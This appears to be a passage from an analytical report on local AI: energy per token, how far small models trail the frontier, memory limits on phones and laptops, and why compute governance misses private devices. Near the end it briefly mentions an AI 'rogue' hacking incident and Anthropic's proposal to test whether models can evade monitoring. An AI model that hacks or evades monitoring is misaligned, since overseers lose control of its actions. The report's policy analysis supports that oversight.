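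The 1.4 figure is less certain because it implies that the M4 Max drew about 350 W, twice the 171 W implied by the 2025 results in the table above. The study gives 145 W as the lowest rated power among its machines, presumably the Mac's. If the Mac drew 171 W in both tests, it would beat the B200 per watt, and the per-joule gap would be about half as large.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then simulated a day's traffic of 80 million questions, sending easy ones to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data center. A system that chose the right model 80% of the time would use 64% less energy than one that sent everything to the large model. Nearly all the saving comes from using smaller models, so a data center that ran small models for easy questions could save at least as much.

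### How far small models trail the frontier

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that models on one gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months covers only models that fit entirely in the card's memory at 4 bits, which means up to 28 billion weights on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. Epoch AI fitted one line to the best small models' scores over time, another to the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between them:

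| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests, which at the time included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the first three figures are not independent. On LM Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It has no fixed list of questions that developers could train on, and its lag is the longest.

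Epoch AI's own data contain some signs of the tuning to tests that it warned about. These models all scored 60 or 61% on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Weights | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 4B (Tencent) | 4 billion | 61% | 52% |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | 8 billion | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B, distilled from R1 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15 billion | 60% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Not public | 60% | 77% |

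Hunyuan 4B had caught up with a ten-month-old closed model on GPQA Diamond but was 25 points behind it on MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, all in biology, physics and chemistry, so a developer can raise a model's score by training it on a modest amount of similar material. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions on many more subjects. The low MMLU-Pro scores might also reflect a lack of general knowledge in very small models, or differences in how developers and outside testers ran the tests. In any of these cases, a single benchmark score is weak evidence of a small model's overall capability.

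#### The best small model of late 2026

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released on August 14, 2026, is the strongest model known to fit on one gaming card. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 24 GB of memory for the 4-bit version and describes 32 GB as comfortable. The model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which by then combined nine tests, including some of agent work. This equaled the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). According to a commenter in anana_'s thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, it also beat every open model with 40 to 150 billion weights.

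In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, the 753-billion-weight model, matched GPT-5.4, a closed model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, on March 5. Qwen3.8 27B came out five months after GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower than GLM-5.2, so it trailed the closed frontier by at least five months. In the same month, the best open model, Kimi K3, scored 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

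Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20, apparently because the company has switched to a harder version of the index. The earlier score of 52 can be compared only with other scores from the summer.

A second estimate of the lag comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token and would fit on the same cards, scored 144.9 in February 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.6 eleven months earlier. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year and the small model's score could be off by several points, so its lag might be 5 to 14 months. Both estimates are consistent with the range Epoch AI found in 2025. They give the lag at release, which grows until a better small model comes out.

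#### Open models of any size

From January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between the best open-weight models of any size and the closed frontier, up from three months in its previous estimate. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not clearly better. This method favors open models when the difference is unclear. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the lag to six months.

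The true gap is probably wider, because open models do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. Still, the small models lag by roughly 5 to 11 months, not much longer than the 4 to 6 months for open models of any size. Models that fit on a gaming card therefore seem to be only a few months behind larger open models on these tests.

### Knowledge, long tasks and agents

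Multiple-choice exams are a poor test of factual knowledge, because a model can pick the right answer out of ten without being able to produce it unaided. Small models have less room for facts. At 4 bits each, 27 billion weights take up less than 14 GB, and they have to hold grammar, programming and reasoning as well as names and dates. In the study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the local models together covered over 93% of questions in creative fields and the humanities but only 60% in architecture and engineering. A device can look up missing facts on the internet or in a stored encyclopedia, but its model then has to process more text for each answer.

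Agent work is harder because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task without a mistake 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. A gap that looks small on single questions can be large on long tasks. The first version of the Intelligence per Watt study left out agents and long documents. Saad-Falcon and colleagues said local models trail the frontier by up to 45 points in those areas.

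The revised version includes 245 agent tasks. The strongest model tested on a Mac with 128 GB of memory, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 14% of a set of research and assistant tasks and 38% of a set of command-line tasks. Qwen3 30B, which would fit on a gaming graphics card, completed 6% of the first set. The same models scored only about two percentage points higher on a server with eight H100s, so the low scores come mostly from the models and the difficulty of the tasks. These models are from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

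In Artificial Analysis's test, Qwen3.8 27B read 9.87 billion tokens and wrote 128 million, or about 77 read for each one written. Most of the input was probably the same context, sent again at each step. Each task took 29 minutes on average, even on data center hardware. On home machines, software bottlenecks can matter as much as memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

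### Thinking longer instead of using a bigger model

Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, according to Epoch AI, and their outputs have been growing 5-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. On a phone, generating 20,000 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model would use 3,000 to 9,000 J, at 0.15 to 0.45 J per token. At 4 W, each answer would take 13 to 38 minutes, and a full battery would last for 6 to 18 answers. If outputs keep growing at close to that rate, they will increase the energy per answer by a far larger factor than better chips reduce it.

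Long answers also take up memory. Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion weights on an RTX 5090 assumes 8,000 tokens of context. At 20,000 tokens, Epoch estimates that the KV cache would grow from 6.6 to 15 GiB, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for recent models, since Nemotron 3.5 Bolt fits a 128,000-token context on a smaller card.

The extra thinking does make a small model much better. The AI vendor Qubrid reports the scores of Qwen3.8 27B on the summer version of the Intelligence Index at different settings:

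| Setting | Score | Tokens written for the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35 | 26 million |
| Medium reasoning | 44 | 75 million |
| Highest reasoning | 52 | Not given |

Medium reasoning used almost three times as many tokens, and so roughly three times the energy to generate them, and scored nine points higher. The previous version, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38 with reasoning. Alibaba's training improvements let the new model nearly match that score without reasoning, which saves far more energy than a better chip could in the same time.

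A phone without enough memory for a larger model can still let a small one reason for longer, if its owner is willing to wait. In early 2025, reasoning was enough for Alibaba's QwQ 32B to score 48 on the version of the index then in use, against 26 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B and 47 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a frontier model that answered without reasoning.

But large models can think too. OpenAI's o3, released in the same month as GPT-4.1, scored 67. Thinking also can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it helps less when a problem is so hard that the model fails every attempt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that local models improved from 8% in 2023 to 32% in 2025 on reasoning problems that took a model of more than 20 billion weights to solve. On easier problems, local models were already close to the larger ones.

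## Whether frontier-level reasoning could run on a local device

The best open-weight models of late 2026 have between 750 billion and 2.8 trillion weights, roughly 30 to 100 times as many as the best model that fits on one gaming card. A home machine that could run one of them would have near-frontier reasoning now. No phone, laptop or gaming PC can do this yet, and memory limits them well before energy per operation does.

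### The largest open models of 2026

Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. TrustList's *Ergo* lists 1.1 trillion weights, of which the model uses 55 billion for each token. The model card from the Chinese company DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion weights for V4 Pro, with 49 billion used per token, and 285 billion for the smaller V4 Flash, with 13 billion used per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion per token, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

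The table uses the same assumptions as before: 4 bits per weight, 3.7 pJ per bit for memory, and the H100's peak efficiency for arithmetic. It leaves out the context and the power a chip draws just by being on, so the energy figures are minimums.

| Model | Weights | Used per token | Size at 4 bits | Read per token | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | 143 GB | 6.5 GB | 0.21 J |
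| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | 27.5 GB | 0.89 J |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 24.5 GB | 0.80 J |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 1.69 J |

V4 Pro is almost half as large again as Ergo but uses less energy per token, because fewer of its weights are in use.

Four bits per weight is a realistic assumption for these models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company trained K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, to work with 4-bit weights, so compressing to that level should reduce accuracy only slightly. Going much lower is riskier. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That is 2.3 bits per weight, well below the 3.5 bits at which accuracy starts to fall quickly.

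The biggest models are getting bigger. Before Moonshot released K3 in July, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion weights (Prothom Alo, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*). Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Moonshot plans to make its next flagship even larger. Mistral's Large 4, released with open weights in October, has 1 trillion weights (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

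### One answer on a phone

Ergo is a good example because Amazon publishes it at three precisions, and the file sizes show how it is stored. The 4-bit version is 626 GB, rather than the 550 GB expected from 4 bits per weight. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scale to every 32 weights, or a quarter of a bit per weight. The rest is consistent with about 25 billion weights staying at 16 bits.

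The weights exempt from 4-bit compression are probably the ones Ergo uses for every token. The model picks 8 of its 256 experts each time, so for 55 billion weights to be in use, about 21 billion must lie outside those 256 experts. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* shows the same pattern in K3, where the attention layers, the shared experts and the output layer are all exempt from 4-bit compression. If Ergo works this way, the version Amazon released reads about 60 GB per token. An owner could cut that to 27.5 GB by compressing everything to 4 bits, but would probably lose some accuracy. The calculations below assume the owner has done this.

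memory: 27.5 × 10^9 × 8 × 3.7 × 10^-12 = 0.81 J

arithmetic: 110 × 10^9 ÷ (1.4 × 10^12) = 0.08 J

The total energy is 0.89 J per token, of which arithmetic uses 9%. Even if logic became 200 times as efficient, an optimistic estimate of how much conventional chips can still improve, the phone's energy use per token would fall by only about 9%.

A recent flagship phone can read at most 77 GB/s from memory, which limits it to 2.8 tokens per second, though a 4 W power budget would allow 4.5. At that memory-limited speed, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens for a hard problem would take about two hours and use about 18,000 J, or 31% of an iPhone 18 Pro's battery.

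At the 11.3 pJ per bit measured on Nvidia's Orin board, each token would use 2.6 J. Power would then be the tighter limit, allowing 1.6 tokens per second, and the answer would take three and a half hours and use 89% of the battery.

The model cannot run on a real phone because it needs 550 GB of memory and the phone has 12 GB, some of which the operating system and apps use.

### Laptops, desktops and home servers

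The table repeats the calculation for larger machines, as if each had enough memory. The speeds are upper limits set by bandwidth.

| Device | Memory | Ergo's size compared with that memory | Speed if it fit (tokens/s) | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | 46× | 2.8 | 2 hours |
| MacBook Air, M5 | 16 GB | 34× | 5.6 | 1 hour |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 4.3× | 22 | 15 minutes |
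| PC with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | 17× | 65 | 5 minutes |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96 GB | 5.7× | about 44 | 8 minutes |

Power does not limit any of the machines larger than a phone. The RTX 5090 would need 58 to 167 W to read memory and calculate at its top speed, and it can draw 575 W. The MacBook Pro would need 20 to 57 W, and the answer would use 5 to 14% of its larger battery. For these machines, more operations per joule would mostly reduce heat and noise.

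Linking several computers already solves the memory problem for anyone who can afford it. Seven M5 Ultra Mac Studios have 672 GB between them and cost about $38,500. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds some of the model's layers and the machines work in turn, so one user gets no more than the 44 tokens per second of a single machine. Alderson is otherwise pessimistic about local AI but agrees that it is useful for people who can spend this much on a cluster. The cluster is poor value compared with Amazon's service, which charges $3 per million tokens that Ergo writes. At that price a 20,000-token answer costs 6 cents, and $38,500 would buy about 640,000 such answers.

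A cheaper way around the memory limit is to keep the experts in flash storage and load only the ones each token needs. In *On Device AI*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wisdom (2023) put the fastest PC drives at 6 GB/s and most phones and PCs below 1 GB/s. If a laptop kept Ergo's 21 billion always-used weights in memory, it would still have to load about 17 GB of experts per token. At 6 GB/s that would take 2.8 seconds, so the 20,000-token answer would take almost 16 hours. Drives have become faster since 2023, and neighboring tokens often use some of the same experts, but even with a fivefold improvement the answer would take three hours.

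### Changing one thing at a time

The next table is for the phone again, with one assumption changed in each row. Unless a row lists a different value, the model is Ergo, the answer is 20,000 tokens long, and the memory delivers 77 GB/s.

| Change | Energy per token | Speed (tokens/s) | Time | Battery used | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 J | 2.8 | 2 hours | 31% | Memory size, then bandwidth |
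| Logic 200 times as efficient | 0.81 J | 2.8 | 2 hours | 28% | Memory size, then bandwidth |
| Memory at 1 pJ per bit | 0.30 J | 2.8 | 2 hours | 10% | Memory size, then bandwidth |
| Unlimited bandwidth | 0.89 J | 4.5 | 74 minutes | 31% | Memory size, then heat |
| A 500-token answer | 0.89 J | 2.8 | 3 minutes | under 1% | Memory size |
| A 50,000-token answer | 0.89 J | 2.8 | 5 hours | 78% | Memory size, then bandwidth |
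| Weights built into the circuits | 0.08 J | about 50 | 7 minutes | 3% | Chip area |
| A model with 35 billion weights, 3 billion in use | 0.05 J | 51 | 7 minutes | 2% | Memory size, narrowly |
| A model with 8 billion weights, all in use | 0.13 J | 19 | 17 minutes | 4% | What the model can do |

Lower-energy memory access would help far more than better logic, but it doesn't change the result, because the 1 pJ figure is a projection for on-chip memory, which would hold a few gigabytes at most. Such memory would also remove the bandwidth limit. If the phone had 550 GB of it, it could write 13 tokens per second and finish in 25 minutes.

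The length of the answer matters as much as any hardware change. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 writes about 50,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own coding test, less than half as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A model that wrote 100,000 would keep the phone busy for ten hours and need one and a half battery charges. The most thorough settings use the most tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that the model used 170 million tokens on the company's full set of tests, against a median of 72 million for comparable models.

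Fixed-weight chips come closest to making the energy trivial. Taalas's HC1 uses about 0.012 J per token for 8 billion weights, and scaling that up to Ergo's 55 billion active weights gives 0.08 J. But fixed-weight hardware needs circuits for all 1.1 trillion weights, including the 95% that are idle for any given token. At the HC1's density, that takes 137 chips totaling 112,000 square millimeters, about ten times the area of the front of a phone. The HC2 targets 20 billion weights, so if it is the same size, 55 chips would be enough, with four times the area of the front of a phone. A desktop box could hold them, but only a large market would bring down the price.

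Using a smaller model is the only change in the table that gets a capable model onto something like a current phone. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the model in the table with 35 billion weights, takes up 17.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. It would need a phone with about 24 GB of memory, or one with 16 GB if the weights were compressed to about 2 bits each.

DeepSeek's V4 Flash has less than a fifth as many weights as its V4 Pro. According to DeepSeek, Flash reasons about as well as Pro when given a larger thinking budget, but falls slightly behind on factual knowledge and the most complex agent work. Flash can generate almost four times as many tokens as Pro for the same energy. At 4 bits per weight, it is slightly too large for the MacBook Pro with the most memory. At 3 bits it would take up 107 GB and fit, but lose some accuracy. The laptop could then, in principle, generate a 20,000-token answer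 in about three minutes using 1% of its battery. Even with the lost accuracy, this is probably the strongest reasoning available on a laptop in 2026.

### The forecast of 2023

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Patel and Wisdom predicted that models of its scale would never run on laptops or phones, even after five more years of hardware improvements. They expected specialized circuits to solve the arithmetic problem within a few years, but did not expect a solution for the memory traffic of a single user.

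From this they derived a maximum model size. They assumed that a useful assistant must write at least 8.3 tokens per second, which they estimated is about as fast as people read, and that other software and the stored context take half the bandwidth. For an iPhone 14, the maximum was about 4 billion 4-bit weights.

The prediction about size has held so far. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, which would take up 900 GB at 4 bits per weight. That is 75 times the memory of an iPhone 18 Pro and seven times that of the largest MacBook Pro. A year and a half of the five years remains, and memory prices make a sudden jump in device memory unlikely.

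By the same rule, however, a phone with 77 GB/s of memory bandwidth can now run a model that reads about 9 billion weights per token, and an M5 Max laptop can run one that reads about 74 billion, which is more than the 55 billion Ergo uses. Patel and Wisdom assumed that a model reads all its weights for every token, but mixture-of-experts models read only some of them, so the obstacle on a top laptop is now storing the weights rather than bandwidth. Human reading speed is also now too slow a target. Users don't usually read the 20,000 tokens of working that a reasoning model writes before it answers, and at 8.3 tokens per second they would wait 40 minutes for the model to write them.

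Patel and Wisdom's forecast was wrong about ability. They called their ceiling a limit on "how large and powerful local AI can get", but small models have since become much more powerful without becoming larger. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a 128 GB laptop, scored 141 in August 2025, and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which fits on a 32 GB laptop, scored 145 in February 2026. GPT-4's uncertainty range doesn't overlap with that of either newer model. GPT-4 may still recall more obscure facts, which an index built from reasoning, science and coding tests would largely not measure.

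Patel and Wisdom partly anticipated this. They described giving small models the performance of the previous generation's large ones as one of the most important developments of the time, but they underestimated how far it would go.

### Today's frontier on a later device

A future phone could match the frontier of 2026 by running one of today's large models or a much smaller model that is just as good.

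The top iPhone had 6 GB of memory in 2022 and 12 GB in 2026, a doubling in four years. At that pace, an iPhone would take about 22 years, or five and a half more doublings, to reach the 550 GB that Ergo needs. The largest laptops need only a little more than two doublings, so a very expensive laptop could hold Ergo in the mid-2030s. The memory shortage will probably delay both dates.

A new design might reduce how much memory a large model needs. GLM-5.4, released in December 2026, uses what Z.ai calls a Loop Transformer, which Mistral says allows deeper reasoning without more parameters. The name suggests that the model passes each token through the same layers several times. On a device with little on-chip memory, each extra pass would require reading those weights again, so the design would save memory but use more energy per token. This would suit laptops and desktops, which have spare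 power but too little memory, better than phones.

Smaller models will bring frontier-level reasoning to local devices much sooner. Developers have recently made large gains without adding weights by using more computation in the last stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Z.ai used this method to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months. The score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, and the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3 with the same 2.8 trillion weights, and Huxiu reports that the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from about 44 to about 55. The method doesn't require a large model, though a small one may have less capacity to retain what it learns.

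Other scores suggest that small models are further behind than they looked in the summer. Qwen3.8 27B was 8 points behind Kimi K3 on the summer version of that index. On the harder version that followed, it scores 20 and K3 about 44, a gap of about 24, assuming both scores come from the same version and comparable settings. Easy tests make models look more alike because the stronger ones already answer nearly all the questions correctly.

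Models that run on a gaming PC will probably match the late-2026 frontier on single hard questions about a year later, in line with the 5- to 14-month lags measured so far. Day-long agent tasks will take longer, perhaps two or three years, but this is a guess because nobody has tracked small models on such tasks for long enough to fit a trend. Phones will take longer than PCs because they can only fit smaller models.

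Better chips have only a small effect on these dates. If memory energy fell by a factor of 1.4 to 3 over the next decade, each answer would use less energy and the phone would run cooler. Extra training raised K3's score by 11 points in about three months with no change in hardware.

### The frontier of the day

A phone or laptop is much less likely to match the best models of its own time, because every improvement in chips also reaches data centers, where it often helps more. Better logic, for example, helps a data center more than a phone, because arithmetic accounts for about 23% of the energy per token when 32 requests share each read of the weights, compared with 9% for Ergo on a phone.

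Data centers also have far more memory for large models. A single Nvidia GB300 rack has 20 TB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, enough for 36 copies of Ergo or 14 of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot recommends running K3 across at least 64 accelerator chips.

Amazon serves Ergo at over 400 tokens per second, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026) reports up to 2,200 in a faster mode on the company's newest chips. At 2,200 tokens per second, the 20,000-token answer takes about nine seconds, so the data center could write nearly 800 such answers for the same user in the two hours the phone would need for one. It could try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best attempt, or work through a project with hundreds of steps.

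The gap is widest on long tasks. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open models and with closed ones on a range of tests. The table shows the best score in each group and the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE (programming, Amazon's private test) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
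| FrontierSWE v2 (very hard programming) | 31.5 | 69.9 | 9.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

The open models match the closed ones on DeepSWE but score less than a third as much on the longest tasks. Amazon chose the tests and made one of the models, Ergo, but the largest gaps are to Ergo's disadvantage, so bias is unlikely to explain them. The last column is more encouraging, with December's best open models beating April's GPT-5.5 on every test. The open models are months behind, and scores on long tasks have improved greatly in those months.

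Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar estimate from task length, the time a job would take a skilled person. Using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models this way, it finds that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, but that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is doubtful, because the fits cover a short period, and once open models catch up they can no longer copy what closed ones have already shown to be possible.

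Mozilla adds that for tasks of under eight hours, either an open or a closed model will do. If that is right, many people have no practical reason to want current frontier models. But the comparison covers only large open models, which don't fit on a phone or laptop. A private owner can get closest to the frontier with a cluster like the seven Mac Studios, running a model that is about four months behind on average and much further behind on the longest tasks.

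## What local models mean for compute governance

A private owner can already run a model about four months behind the frontier on a cluster of desktop computers, or one perhaps a year behind on a gaming PC. The best-known rules for advanced AI apply to the companies that train models in large data centers, not to these owners. Compute governance works for large data centers because, unlike private devices, they are hard to hide and easy to count.

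### Why large computing sites are easy to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes four features that make hardware a better point of control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large AI projects are easy to detect, because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of power in one place. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep someone from getting them. It can also measure computing power and check the figures that companies report. Only a few firms can design the chips, build the lithography machines that print them, or manufacture them. These features let a government find out who is developing advanced AI and influence who can develop it.

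An H100 does at most about 10^15 FP16 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations that finishes in 100 days needs at least 12,000 of them. The chips alone would draw 8 MW, about as much as 7,000 average US homes. Real runs reach only part of each chip's peak speed, so they need more chips.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while the controlled nuclear technologies he compares them with have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that rules tied to scale put the burden on large companies that can bear it rather than on users.

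Hardly any of this holds for a model on a private device. A model with 27 billion weights is a file of about 14 GB, which anyone can copy onto a memory stick. A PC draws no more power running it than running a demanding game. If IDC's forecast is right, manufacturers will ship nearly 1.2 billion phones and PCs in 2027.

### What the levers reach

| Lever | What triggers it | Who must act | Effect on a model already on a private device |
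|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | More than 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (California) | The developer | None |
| Chip export controls | A chip's performance and destination | Chip sellers | None, though they limit which chips some buyers can get |
| Cloud-provider duties | Large rentals of computing power | The cloud company | None |
| Registration of clusters (proposed) | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The cluster's owner | None, unless the owner has a very large cluster |

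**Training thresholds.** Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a possible systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the same threshold for reporting.

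Most models that fit on a home machine were probably trained with far less computation than the EU and California thresholds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/18 of the EU threshold and 1/180 of California's. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, but the duties would fall on the developer, not on someone who downloaded a copy.

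California's law has gaps even for the large companies it covers. It did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Office of the Governor of California, 2026).

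The thresholds also don't account for how people use a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, US and UK approaches and finds that none imposes duties on running a model. A developer can stay below a threshold by building on an existing model, or by having a smaller one make many attempts at each problem. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model used much more computation per answer.

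This loophole is more useful to companies than to people at home because it requires extra computation per answer. Even if a phone had room for Amazon's Ergo, it would need two hours to write one long answer, so a hundred attempts would take more than eight days.

US rules introduced in 2022 and 2023 restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the rules depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power in the cloud. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities.

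Most consumer hardware falls outside export controls. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, finds that every MacBook chip in its comparison is available worldwide without restriction. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is an exception, because its performance exceeded the 2023 limit for China.

The controls may still affect local AI indirectly. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and with fewer chips they may train weaker ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Despite this advantage, Chinese models trail the frontier by only a short time.

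Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work uses. Classifiers using data like this have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Biden's executive order on AI required providers to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, and to verify the identity of foreign customers.

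A compute provider can refuse a suspicious customer, but the customer can split the work among several providers. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need a provider, so this check doesn't apply to them. Training spread over many small sites would weaken provider checks further, and Belfield says that advances in such training would also weaken his own proposals.

**Registering small clusters.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would require clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be registered and monitored. The owner of the chips, who could be a private individual, would be responsible for registering them. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kW, or eight times what a standard US household circuit can supply continuously, so one gaming PC would be far below the threshold.

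The limit would restrict training much more than use. Sixteen H100s at peak speed would need 200 years for a training run of 10^26 operations and 20 years for one of 10^25, but only about 13 months for one the size of gpt-oss-20b's. Together they have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to run Ergo or DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 4 bits per weight. An owner just under the limit could therefore run a near-frontier open model without registering, but could not train one.

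### Anthropic's figure of 10^26

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the last stage of training. Companies would wait to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records.

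This is a serious problem for a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's definition counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the total, and an Anthropic employee has said that the company's figure does too, so the two numbers are comparable. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 therefore fall below California's threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of them. Ansari's hardware paper cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, which would now exempt most of Anthropic's recent models.

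backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The post refers to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development. As the post describes it, Plan A would make new training methods public, on the theory that governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. Another commenter concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan assumes, so an international pause could not last as long.

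In a reply, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov is more cautious. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its 2026 models, so its most capable ones may have used more. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the latest methods are three times as efficient, both of which are his guesses, a newcomer would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

Even a run of 10^25 operations would keep about 1,200 H100s busy for 100 days, drawing more than 0.8 MW. That is far more than a private owner could run, and a government could probably find it if it knew where to look. Power use alone would not identify it, since an ordinary data center can draw as much. The disclosure matters for local AI mostly because it suggests that more organizations could train a strong model, and any of them could publish the weights.

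Kaplan does not think loss should replace compute as the single limit either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning improved the later ones. A cap on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic instead proposes testing what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and measuring how much of the work of building new models AI already does. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This would let them assess a model before its release, while its developer still has full control of it.

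### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

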